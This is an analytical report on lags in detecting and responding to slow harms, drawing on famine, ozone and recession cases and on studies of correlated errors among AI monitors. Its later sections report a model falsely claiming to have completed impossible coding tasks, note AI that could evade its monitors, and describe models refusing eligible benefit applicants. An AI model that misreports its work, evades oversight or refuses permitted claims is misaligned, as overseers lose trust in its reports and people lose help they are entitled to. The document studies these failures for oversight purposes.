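Specialists in conflict prevention agree that nobody can head off a crisis without early warning. George and Holl (1997) start from this point in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, then examine the opportunities that governments miss once they have a warning. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, describes the same pattern in three decades of food crises in the Horn of Africa and the Sahel. Aid organisations kept improving their monitoring because they assumed that more accurate warnings would bring earlier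 help. The warnings did improve, but help still came late. Famine resembles the slow harms of AI more closely than war does, because food crises are slow-onset disasters, as Bailey writes in *Managing Famine Risk*. Rains fail, prices rise and families sell their animals months before large numbers of people starve.

### A famine, the ozone layer and a recession

In August 2010 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and a UN unit that monitors food in Somalia began to warn of a crisis in the south. Over the next 11 months they issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) notes that in March 2011 they warned specifically of famine. Funding stayed flat until 20 July, when the UN declared a famine. Donors gave $309 million in the seven months before the declaration and $316 million in the month after it.

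*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates that the emergency caused about 258,000 extra deaths, though other assumptions about normal death rates give a figure as low as 143,000. The extra deaths began in October 2010, two months after the warnings began, and exceeded 20,000 a month from May 2011. Detection therefore added almost no delay, and people died while donors were deciding.

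Better forecasts might still have helped a little. One donor told Bailey that a February 2011 warning of a possible severe crisis due to poor rains was "not useful to unlock resources". Donors paid more attention to estimates of deaths and malnutrition than to rainfall, so Bailey asked the monitoring organisations to forecast deaths and malnutrition. An AI system might be able to do this cheaply, but Bailey cautions against relying on technical improvements because decades of them have not brought earlier action.

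The donors had several reasons to wait. An official who pays to prevent a famine that never comes appears to have wasted public money, because nobody can easily prove that the spending prevented anything, and she may damage her career. One who pays too late shares the blame with every other donor. Television coverage can force ministers to act, but it depends on pictures of suffering, which don't exist before the emergency. In Somalia, Western governments also gave priority to keeping aid away from al Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the worst-affected areas, and American law made aid workers liable to prosecution if their supplies reached it. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, judge that the warnings were good enough, but that agencies lacked the staff on the ground, access, money, operating capacity and legal protection to respond. A better forecast might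 have brought in money, but it would not have given the agencies access to the areas al Shabaab controlled.

Detection played a larger part in protecting the ozone layer. In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. On a simple count, governments took 13 years to act on an early warning.

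For most of those years, though, the warning was a theory, and manufacturers could dispute it. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol about two years later. It is unclear how much the hole hastened the agreement, because diplomats were already negotiating and scientists did not yet agree on what caused the hole. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 based on the theory. So some governments will act on a good prediction, but others may need to see damage first.

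Policymakers responded to the American recession of 2007–09 before it was officially declared. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, decides when American recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) put the start of the recession in December 2007, a year earlier. Employment had fallen every month since then, but one of the two main estimates of economic output had risen in the first half of 2008, while the other had stayed below its 2007 peak. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) notes that the committee can take a year or more to date a recession. According to the committee's list of *Official BCDC Announcements*, it dated the end of this recession to June 2009 and announced it nearly 15 months later.

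Congress passed a stimulus bill before the committee announced that there was a recession. The Social Security Administration's *President Signs Public Law 110-185* (2008) records that the House passed the bill on 29 January 2008, the Senate passed it on 7 February, and President Bush signed it on 13 February. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the first payments to households went out on 28 April, seven months before the committee's announcement.

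The committee dates recessions for the historical record, so it can take its time, and its delay is little evidence of what officials knew. In early 2008 legislators could see that the economy was weakening, but few people foresaw the financial collapse that autumn. The first stimulus was worth about $150 billion. A second, of about $787 billion, became law in February 2009, 14 months after the recession began. The gap was partly due to politics, since an election and a change of president came in between, and partly due to people having detected a downturn without knowing how large it would be.

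These cases also come from a biased sample, because researchers can study an ignored warning only if somebody gave one. Studies of failed responses leave out harms that nobody noticed, so they can't show how often detection fails. Detection did fail for a time with the gap in young people's employment, which nobody reported for about three years.

### Cutting one lag out of four

Invented figures can help show the value of faster detection. Suppose a harm to entry-level jobs takes 36 months to detect, about as long as the real gap did. Researchers then need 24 months to establish the cause, the legislature takes 36 to adopt a remedy, and the remedy takes 24 to work. The response window is 100 months. AI could cut only the detection lag, by 75%, or it could also halve the attribution lag and shorten the decision by a quarter.

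| Months | Without AI | AI speeds up detection | AI speeds up detection, attribution and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Attribution lag | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Decision lag | 36 | 36 | 27 |
| Implementation lag | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 120 | 93 | 72 |
| With a window of 100 months | 20 late | 7 early | 28 early |
| With a window of 50 months | 70 late | 43 late | 22 late |

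If the window stays at 100 months, faster detection is enough by itself. The remedy comes 7 months early instead of 20 months late. Although 84 of the original 120 months of delay had nothing to do with detection, that is not a reason to dismiss early warning.

The result changes if AI also makes the harm spread faster and halves the window. Correction was 20 months late without AI and is 22 months late with it, because AI shortens the response by 48 months but the window by 50. The decision and implementation alone take 51 months, so better monitoring can't close that gap. The remedy would come a month late even if people detected the harm and understood its cause on the day it began.

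The assumption that AI would shorten the decision by a quarter is probably the most generous in the table, because nobody has yet measured how much sooner an AI tool brought a law into force. Without that reduction, the total would be 81 months. The figures are also based on the window closing on a fixed date, but the cost of reversing a harm would probably rise gradually, so a remedy two months late might cost only slightly more than one on time.

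### Deciding before the alarm

A government can avoid much of the decision lag by agreeing on its response before the harm appears, as Friedman proposed for slumps. Economists call taxes and benefits that adjust by themselves in a recession automatic stabilisers. They are small in the United States compared with those in other countries, according to Brookings' *Recession Ready*, a collection of proposals for strengthening them, so Congress has often voted for extra spending during downturns.

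One of the proposals is by Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Her rule compares the average unemployment rate over the past three months with the lowest such average in the previous year. If the current average is at least half a percentage point higher, a recession has probably begun. Suppose the lowest average was 4.0%, and unemployment in the next three months is 4.2%, 4.5% and 4.8%. The new average is 4.5%, so the rule triggers. Averaging over three months helps prevent one odd figure from triggering the rule.

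Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* proposed that the government respond by sending everyone a lump sum, regardless of income, with the payments adding up to about 0.7% of annual economic output. It would pay again in later years only if unemployment had risen by at least two percentage points in total. Nobody would have to agree during the recession on whether to act, how much to spend or who should get the money.

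*Recession Ready* predicts that the rule would take effect within a few months of the start of a recession. Congress was about as quick in 2008, so the rule might not have delivered the first payments any sooner. But the 2008 bill passed 385 to 35 in the House and 81 to 16 in the Senate, and legislators are not always so united. The rule would also have committed the government to further payments if the recession became severe, without a new vote.

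The rule can mislead because it is based on past patterns, and a rise in unemployment with a different cause can also trigger it. In the summer of 2024 the unemployment figures met its condition, but Sahm said she didn't think a recession had begun, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work.

Aid organisations have also tried triggers. Bailey reports that in 2006 the UN's World Food Programme took out a contract with the insurer Axa Re that would pay out if an index of rainfall in Ethiopia fell far enough. Ethiopia's safety net programme, which gives cash and food to about 7.6 million people, has a contingency fund of up to 20% of its budget and a larger reserve for severe crises. The safety net helped keep vulnerable families out of destitution in 2011, but the reserve was slow to pay out. A trigger doesn't save much time if officials still have to approve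 each payment.

A trigger that fires too often wastes money, but Bailey's figures suggest that governments can afford quite a few false alarms. In Wajir, a district of Kenya, acting early in a drought would cost about $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action prevents the emergency, then acting on every alarm saves money as long as enough of the alarms are real:

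share of alarms that must be real = cost of early action ÷ cost of an emergency response

That comes to about one in three in Wajir and one in eight in southern Ethiopia. A monitor like the one described earlier, with nine real alarms out of 59, would be just accurate enough for southern Ethiopia but not for Wajir. The calculation counts only money, and including the lives saved would justify acting on weaker evidence.

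In the invented example, a trigger could help more than faster detection. If officials needed only three months to release money that the legislature had already approved, the total without any AI would fall from 120 months to 87, compared with 93 if AI sped up detection alone. If AI also shortened detection and attribution, the total would be 48 months, just within the shrunken window of 50.

Legislators still have to spend time agreeing on the trigger, however, and they have to do it before the harm has frightened anyone. Governments may also dislike giving up the choice. Seal and Bailey recommend funds that pay out on pre-agreed warning signs, but expect donors to resist reforms that reduce their power. A trigger also removes only part of the decision lag, since a legislature that regrets the rule can repeal it when the first payment comes due.

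### A trigger for entry-level jobs

Suppose a legislature decides to pay firms to take on trainees whenever employment of 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI falls 10% behind that of their peers in other work. Without the comparison with peers, an ordinary recession would set off the payments. The comparison would not show that AI caused the gap, so the legislature should choose a remedy that is useful whatever the cause. Bailey recommends starting with such "no regret" measures while a warning is uncertain and spending more as the evidence improves. The legislature might therefore pay for a few thousand training places at a gap of 5% and many more at 10%.

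The measure also has to be steady enough to trust. Sahm's rule works partly because the national unemployment rate comes from a large survey. But that survey includes too few young people in occupations exposed to AI to show a fall in their employment quickly. The best-known payroll records belong to ADP, a private company that could stop sharing them. To rely on payroll records, a government would need a law requiring payroll companies to send regular counts to the statistics office.

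Choosing the level that triggers a response needs as much thought as choosing the measure. Monitors of food crises use a common five-phase scale, from minimal to famine. Famine requires, among other things, that more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished and that more than two people in every 10,000 die each day. The scale helped people agree about Somalia in 2011; one specialist told Bailey that nobody argued about whether there was a famine. But large-scale funding began only when the crisis reached the top of the scale, too late to prevent a famine. A scale for AI harms could fail in the same way if people came to treat everything below its highest level as normal. The legislature could guard against this by tying funding to the lower levels.

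A trigger can work only if somebody regularly publishes the number it depends on. Gradual disempowerment therefore can't have a trigger, at least until governments make every ministry record how often its officials overrule AI advice.

Any measure that releases money gives people a reason to manipulate it. A single firm can hardly change the national unemployment rate, but a measure covering a few occupations is easier to move. Suppose a million young people work in the exposed occupations and the gap stands at 9%, just short of the 10% trigger. Employers who together put off hiring 12,000 of them for a few months could push the gap past the trigger and collect subsidies for people they already meant to hire. If the trigger instead imposed a levy on firms that had cut junior jobs, those firms might retitle junior programmers as client advisers to move them into a less exposed occupation.

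Governments can cheat too. *Five levels of famine prevention* notes that national governments often lead the classification of their own food crises, which is sometimes a problem because they have a stake in the result. A finance ministry that expected a large bill for trainees might drop a few occupations from the list or reword a survey, and could probably give a respectable technical reason. If the list depended on usage data, AI companies could influence it by changing what they published.

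The rainfall contract in Ethiopia avoided most of these problems because neither the farmers nor the insurer could change the weather. A jobs trigger can't be as safe, but some precautions would help. An independent statistics office could fix the list of occupations several years ahead, and run the old and new lists side by side whenever it changed them. The government could pay only for trainees whom the firm hired on top of its usual intake. It could also require two sources to agree, such as the household survey and tax records.

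Each precaution makes the trigger slower, more complicated or both. For example, if the trigger used the average of the past 12 months, firms would have to delay hiring for much longer to move the measure, but the average would run about six months behind events. In the invented example, that lag would cancel more than a fifth of the 27 months that faster detection had saved.

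## Whether AI monitors miss the same things as the AI they watch

A trigger for trainee subsidies needs accurate figures, and governments may increasingly use AI to produce them, or to look for harms that nobody counts yet. Critics fear AI monitors would miss the same things as the AI they watch. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no complete list of slow harms to check a monitor against. Researchers have instead given many models questions with known answers and compared their mistakes.

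### What a second monitor adds

Suppose a labour ministry runs two AI monitors, and each misses 10% of harms. It hopes that one will catch what the other misses. Whether that happens depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ (rho). This is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they miss exactly the same harms. If each monitor misses a share p of all harms:

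share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of harms, the share that both miss is the overlap expected by chance plus the extra overlap from similar mistakes. If the monitors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. In a year with 200 harms, 11 would go undetected instead of 2. The second monitor still helps, but it catches only 9 of the 20 harms that the first one misses, compared with 90% of all harms.

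The same formula applies when one system monitors the other. Suppose an employer's software and the ministry's monitor each misjudge 10% of the same pool of applicants. The monitor approves 10% of the software's mistakes if the two systems' errors are independent, and 55% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is a poor guide, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Their measure therefore starts from the agreement beyond chance:

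similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With a correlation of 0.5, the ministry's two monitors would both catch 85.5% of harms and both miss 5.5%, so they would agree on 91%. Their similarity would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

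Researchers had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate judges tend to resemble accurate models, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for it. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger model from Meta correct 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Meta's model scored 51%.

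Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from different developers on public multiple-choice tests and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They didn't establish why, though differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some overlap is expected, because exam writers try to make certain wrong answers tempting.

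Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is closer to the ministry's problem. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest for the same kind of job. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates whom any firm would reject. In a second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when every firm used the same model. So the harm falls mainly on the people whom all the firms turn down.

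### Panels of models

If two models share many errors, perhaps a larger panel would do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority view as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

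independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With an error correlation of 0.391, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6 independent votes (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Human annotators shared errors too, but less, with a corresponding figure of 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three sets of sentences that Kohli used. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so a model counted as wrong had sometimes agreed with a minority of the human annotators.

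*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a law exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote had no way to identify which answer was correct.

These studies mostly used older models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model read pairs of AI-written responses and picked the better one. All three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The formula for two monitors gives a similar figure, about 7.4 times, for models with that correlation that are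 each wrong 8% of the time. If the ministry's monitors, which each miss 10%, had the same correlation, they would both miss the same 6%.

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore realistic for leading models, at least on tasks like these. Spotting a new social harm in a million complaints is a different task, and Hossain and colleagues warn against assuming that their estimates carry over.

Shared errors are especially hard to correct when they all go in the same direction, because averaging several models does not remove them. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that every model tested expected scientific advances later than they came. The typical error ranged from four months to more than two years, depending on the model. Forecasters have also expected advances in AI later than they came, so a minister who asked five models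 how soon such an advance would arrive could wrongly take their agreement as evidence that they were right.

### Who can check the monitors

Outsiders could do these studies because anyone who can question a model can record its answers. Goel and colleagues also used the answers that 130 models gave to each test question, published by Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A ministry that buys access to a model can test it for shared errors in the same way, without the company's help.

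Companies keep most other information to themselves. Makers of closed models typically don't release the reasoning a model writes before its answer, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They often don't disclose a model's size or architecture either, so Kim and colleagues could compare these only for openly released models. An outsider can show that two models make the same mistakes, but usually can't find out whether the models learned them from the same material.

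A company can also change a model without telling its users. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on rules about who qualifies for benefits or insurance payments. Some results did not recur six weeks later with the same questions and setup. A ministry that approved a monitor in March could be using a different model in May under the same name.

Usage data are the hardest to get. For a harm such as people gradually handing decisions to AI, the best evidence is in AI companies' records of what customers ask for and what they do with the answers. Outsiders mostly see the totals a company chooses to publish, as with Anthropic's index. When a company's own researchers look for harm, as Google's did on Reddit, outsiders can repeat the work only if the data are public.

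Regulators can demand more than researchers can, but usually from one company at a time. Kim and colleagues mention New York City's Local Law 144, which makes companies audit their hiring algorithms, and note that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms use the same ones. In their simulation, every firm interviewed a quarter of its applicants, so separate audits of the 20 firms could each find nothing unusual even though a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. To discover this, a regulator would have to follow individual applicants from firm to firm.

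The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself if the documents are inadequate. These powers are for checking whether the makers obey the Act, which does not require them to track how many trainees their customers hire.

### Doctors without their software

A regulator with full access would still need someone who could judge a decision without AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

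In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to help spot growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

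Something other than chance or lost skill could also explain the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. If doctors tended to use the software on the patients most at risk, for instance, those examined without it would have had fewer growths. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would have shown whether they were looking as carefully as before. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though both should have fallen if the doctors had become worse at seeing them. An earlier randomised trial found that the same class of software did not improve detection, which makes it less clear what the doctors would have come to depend on.

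The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but a weak basis for predicting what will happen to tax inspectors or labour investigators. Beginners may be more at risk than experts, because they could fail to acquire a skill at all. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin, published by Anthropic, in which novice software engineers worked faster with AI but developed their skills less. If that holds in other professions, the graduates who still get trainee posts may learn less in them.

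People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them. The same article describes a 2025 study of software developers who believed that AI made them 20–24% faster, when it made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared. But these were experienced developers doing their own kind of work, and they still didn't notice that they were losing time. An official who relies on AI to review case files gets much less feedback than a programmer, who can run the code to see whether it works.

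### Convincing research that is wrong

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI do much of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that, because of shared errors and weak human review, such research could look convincing, pass human checks and still approve a dangerous system, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone.

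The argument concerns tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how well a laboratory experiment predicts behaviour in the real world. Training AI on human approval corrects the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, rely on arguments that people can't follow, and produce far more work than they have time to read.

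Bowkis and colleagues add that a set of individually sound papers can support a false conclusion. Suppose ten AI-written papers all report that a system is safe, and each states its uncertainty accurately, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails at once. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the ten papers would count as about 1.7 independent ones by the formula Kohli used for panels, and a reader who treated them as ten independent papers would be far too confident that the system is safe.

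Bowkis and colleagues make an argument about the future and do not measure how often this happens. They cite current failures as early signs, such as GPT-5.5 claiming in 29% of trials to have completed impossible coding tasks. People can easily catch many of these errors today. The paper also leaves out AI that deliberately evades its monitors, which would make the problem worse.

One reader of the paper replied that people discount work they don't fully trust. People will know that some AI research is bad, even if they can't tell which, so it will change their minds less. In the reader's example, millions of AI-written papers might persuade people only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The harm would then be mostly wasted effort, with some false confidence.

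The reply fairly describes a careful reader. But such a reader needs to know how much to discount a report, and the programmers misjudged their own speed, which suggests that instinct is a poor guide. People also discount some reports more than others. The reader accepted that confirmation bias would cause some errors, and an employer has an obvious reason to take a report that clears its software at face value.

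Slow harms are easier to correct than alignment failures in that they allow more time to discover mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers from its errors by repeated testing, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. They fear that a dangerous AI would leave no time for this. A ministry that wrongly cleared some hiring software might discover its mistake from payroll records a few years later, perhaps in time to act, but a loss of influence over decisions leaves no such record.

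### Reducing the dependence

Hossain and colleagues found that using a monitor from a different company does little by itself to reduce shared errors. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different makers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Mixing leading models with small, older ones that anyone can download made more difference, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two kinds.

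The drawback is that the small models make many mistakes of their own. Suppose an employer's software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 80 are wrong, and the ministry has a second model look at all of them. With error rates and correlations like those that Hossain and colleagues found, the results would be roughly:

| Second model | Its own error rate | Mistakes it catches, out of 80 | Correct decisions it disputes, out of 920 |
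|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 8% | 32 | 32 |
| Small, older open model | 34% | 44 | 304 |

The small model catches more mistakes, but staff would have to examine 348 disputed decisions to find 44 mistakes, compared with 64 decisions to find 32 with the leading model. A ministry with few staff might reasonably choose the leading model, even though it would miss more than half of the mistakes.

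A buyer might do better to choose monitors by evidence about the models than by brand. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to find which pairs of 38 models shared the most patterns of text in their writing, then compared the pairs' mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The least similar pairs had about half as much beyond-chance agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Similarity in the meaning of the models' writing predicted almost nothing about their shared mistakes. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain, so the compression test could help a ministry choose a second monitor but wouldn't make the two independent.

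Data gathered without AI can be more useful than a second AI monitor, even if it is much cruder. Suppose the ministry's AI monitor misses 10% of harms, and a yearly telephone survey of young jobseekers misses half of them. If their misses are independent, together they miss 5% of harms. Two AI monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 5.5% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. The survey's advantage shrinks if AI influences it, for example because a model sorts the answers or respondents use a chatbot to write them. It also shrinks if the survey and the AI overlook a harm for the same reason, such as nobody having thought to ask about it.

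Tests with known answers can show how much two monitors' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted cases, and their own methods needed about 100. The ministry's investigators could thoroughly examine 100 hiring decisions and then give them to both monitors. If each monitor was wrong 10% of the time, two independent monitors would both fail on about one case, and two whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would both fail on five or six. A hundred cases are usually enough to tell these situations apart, but too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.5.

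The average correlation between judges can also be low when they share a blind spot. In one controlled test, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to imitate a group of judges that failed together on certain cases. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority's decisions had become less reliable. The ministry should therefore look separately at groups the judges might all misjudge, such as applicants who spent a year caring for a parent.

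Tests with known answers also go out of date. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that AI judges older than reasoning models badly underestimated the mathematical ability of those models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Similarly, a monitor that did well on last year's hiring software may do badly on this year's. Tests can also include only harms that somebody has already recognised.

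Auditable tools, whose workings outsiders can inspect, address a different weakness. *Confidently Wrong* argues for writing eligibility rules once as a program, so that the same application gets the same answer every month and an applicant's lawyer could follow the program line by line. In the paper's March 2026 tests, the models struggled with exceptions inside exceptions. They never approved anyone who was ineligible, but they refused people who were entitled to help. A second model would probably have repeated some of those refusals. The paper promotes its own rule-based product. Its approach suits benefits law better than the search for new harms, because nobody can write rules in advance for recognising a complaint that nobody has made before.

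A ministry could use a downloadable model to read the complaints, keep a copy of the exact version, and apply a published rule to decide how large an increase calls for an investigation. Outsiders could then rerun the process and dispute particular results. This would make the monitor's errors easier to find, but not less frequent.

Most of these remedies need people who can judge a case without AI, whether to supply the trusted answers, interview the jobseekers or decide who is right when two models disagree. The ministry could have its investigators decide one case in ten before they see the AI's opinion. That would give them practice, supply new test cases regularly and show whether their judgement was getting worse. If the office handled 10,000 cases a year and each took two hours, the unaided work would take 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time investigator.

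One case in ten may not be enough practice, though. The Polish doctors were experienced and kept doing examinations without the software, averaging 34 each in the three months after it arrived, but they may still have got worse. Trainees would need far more practice.
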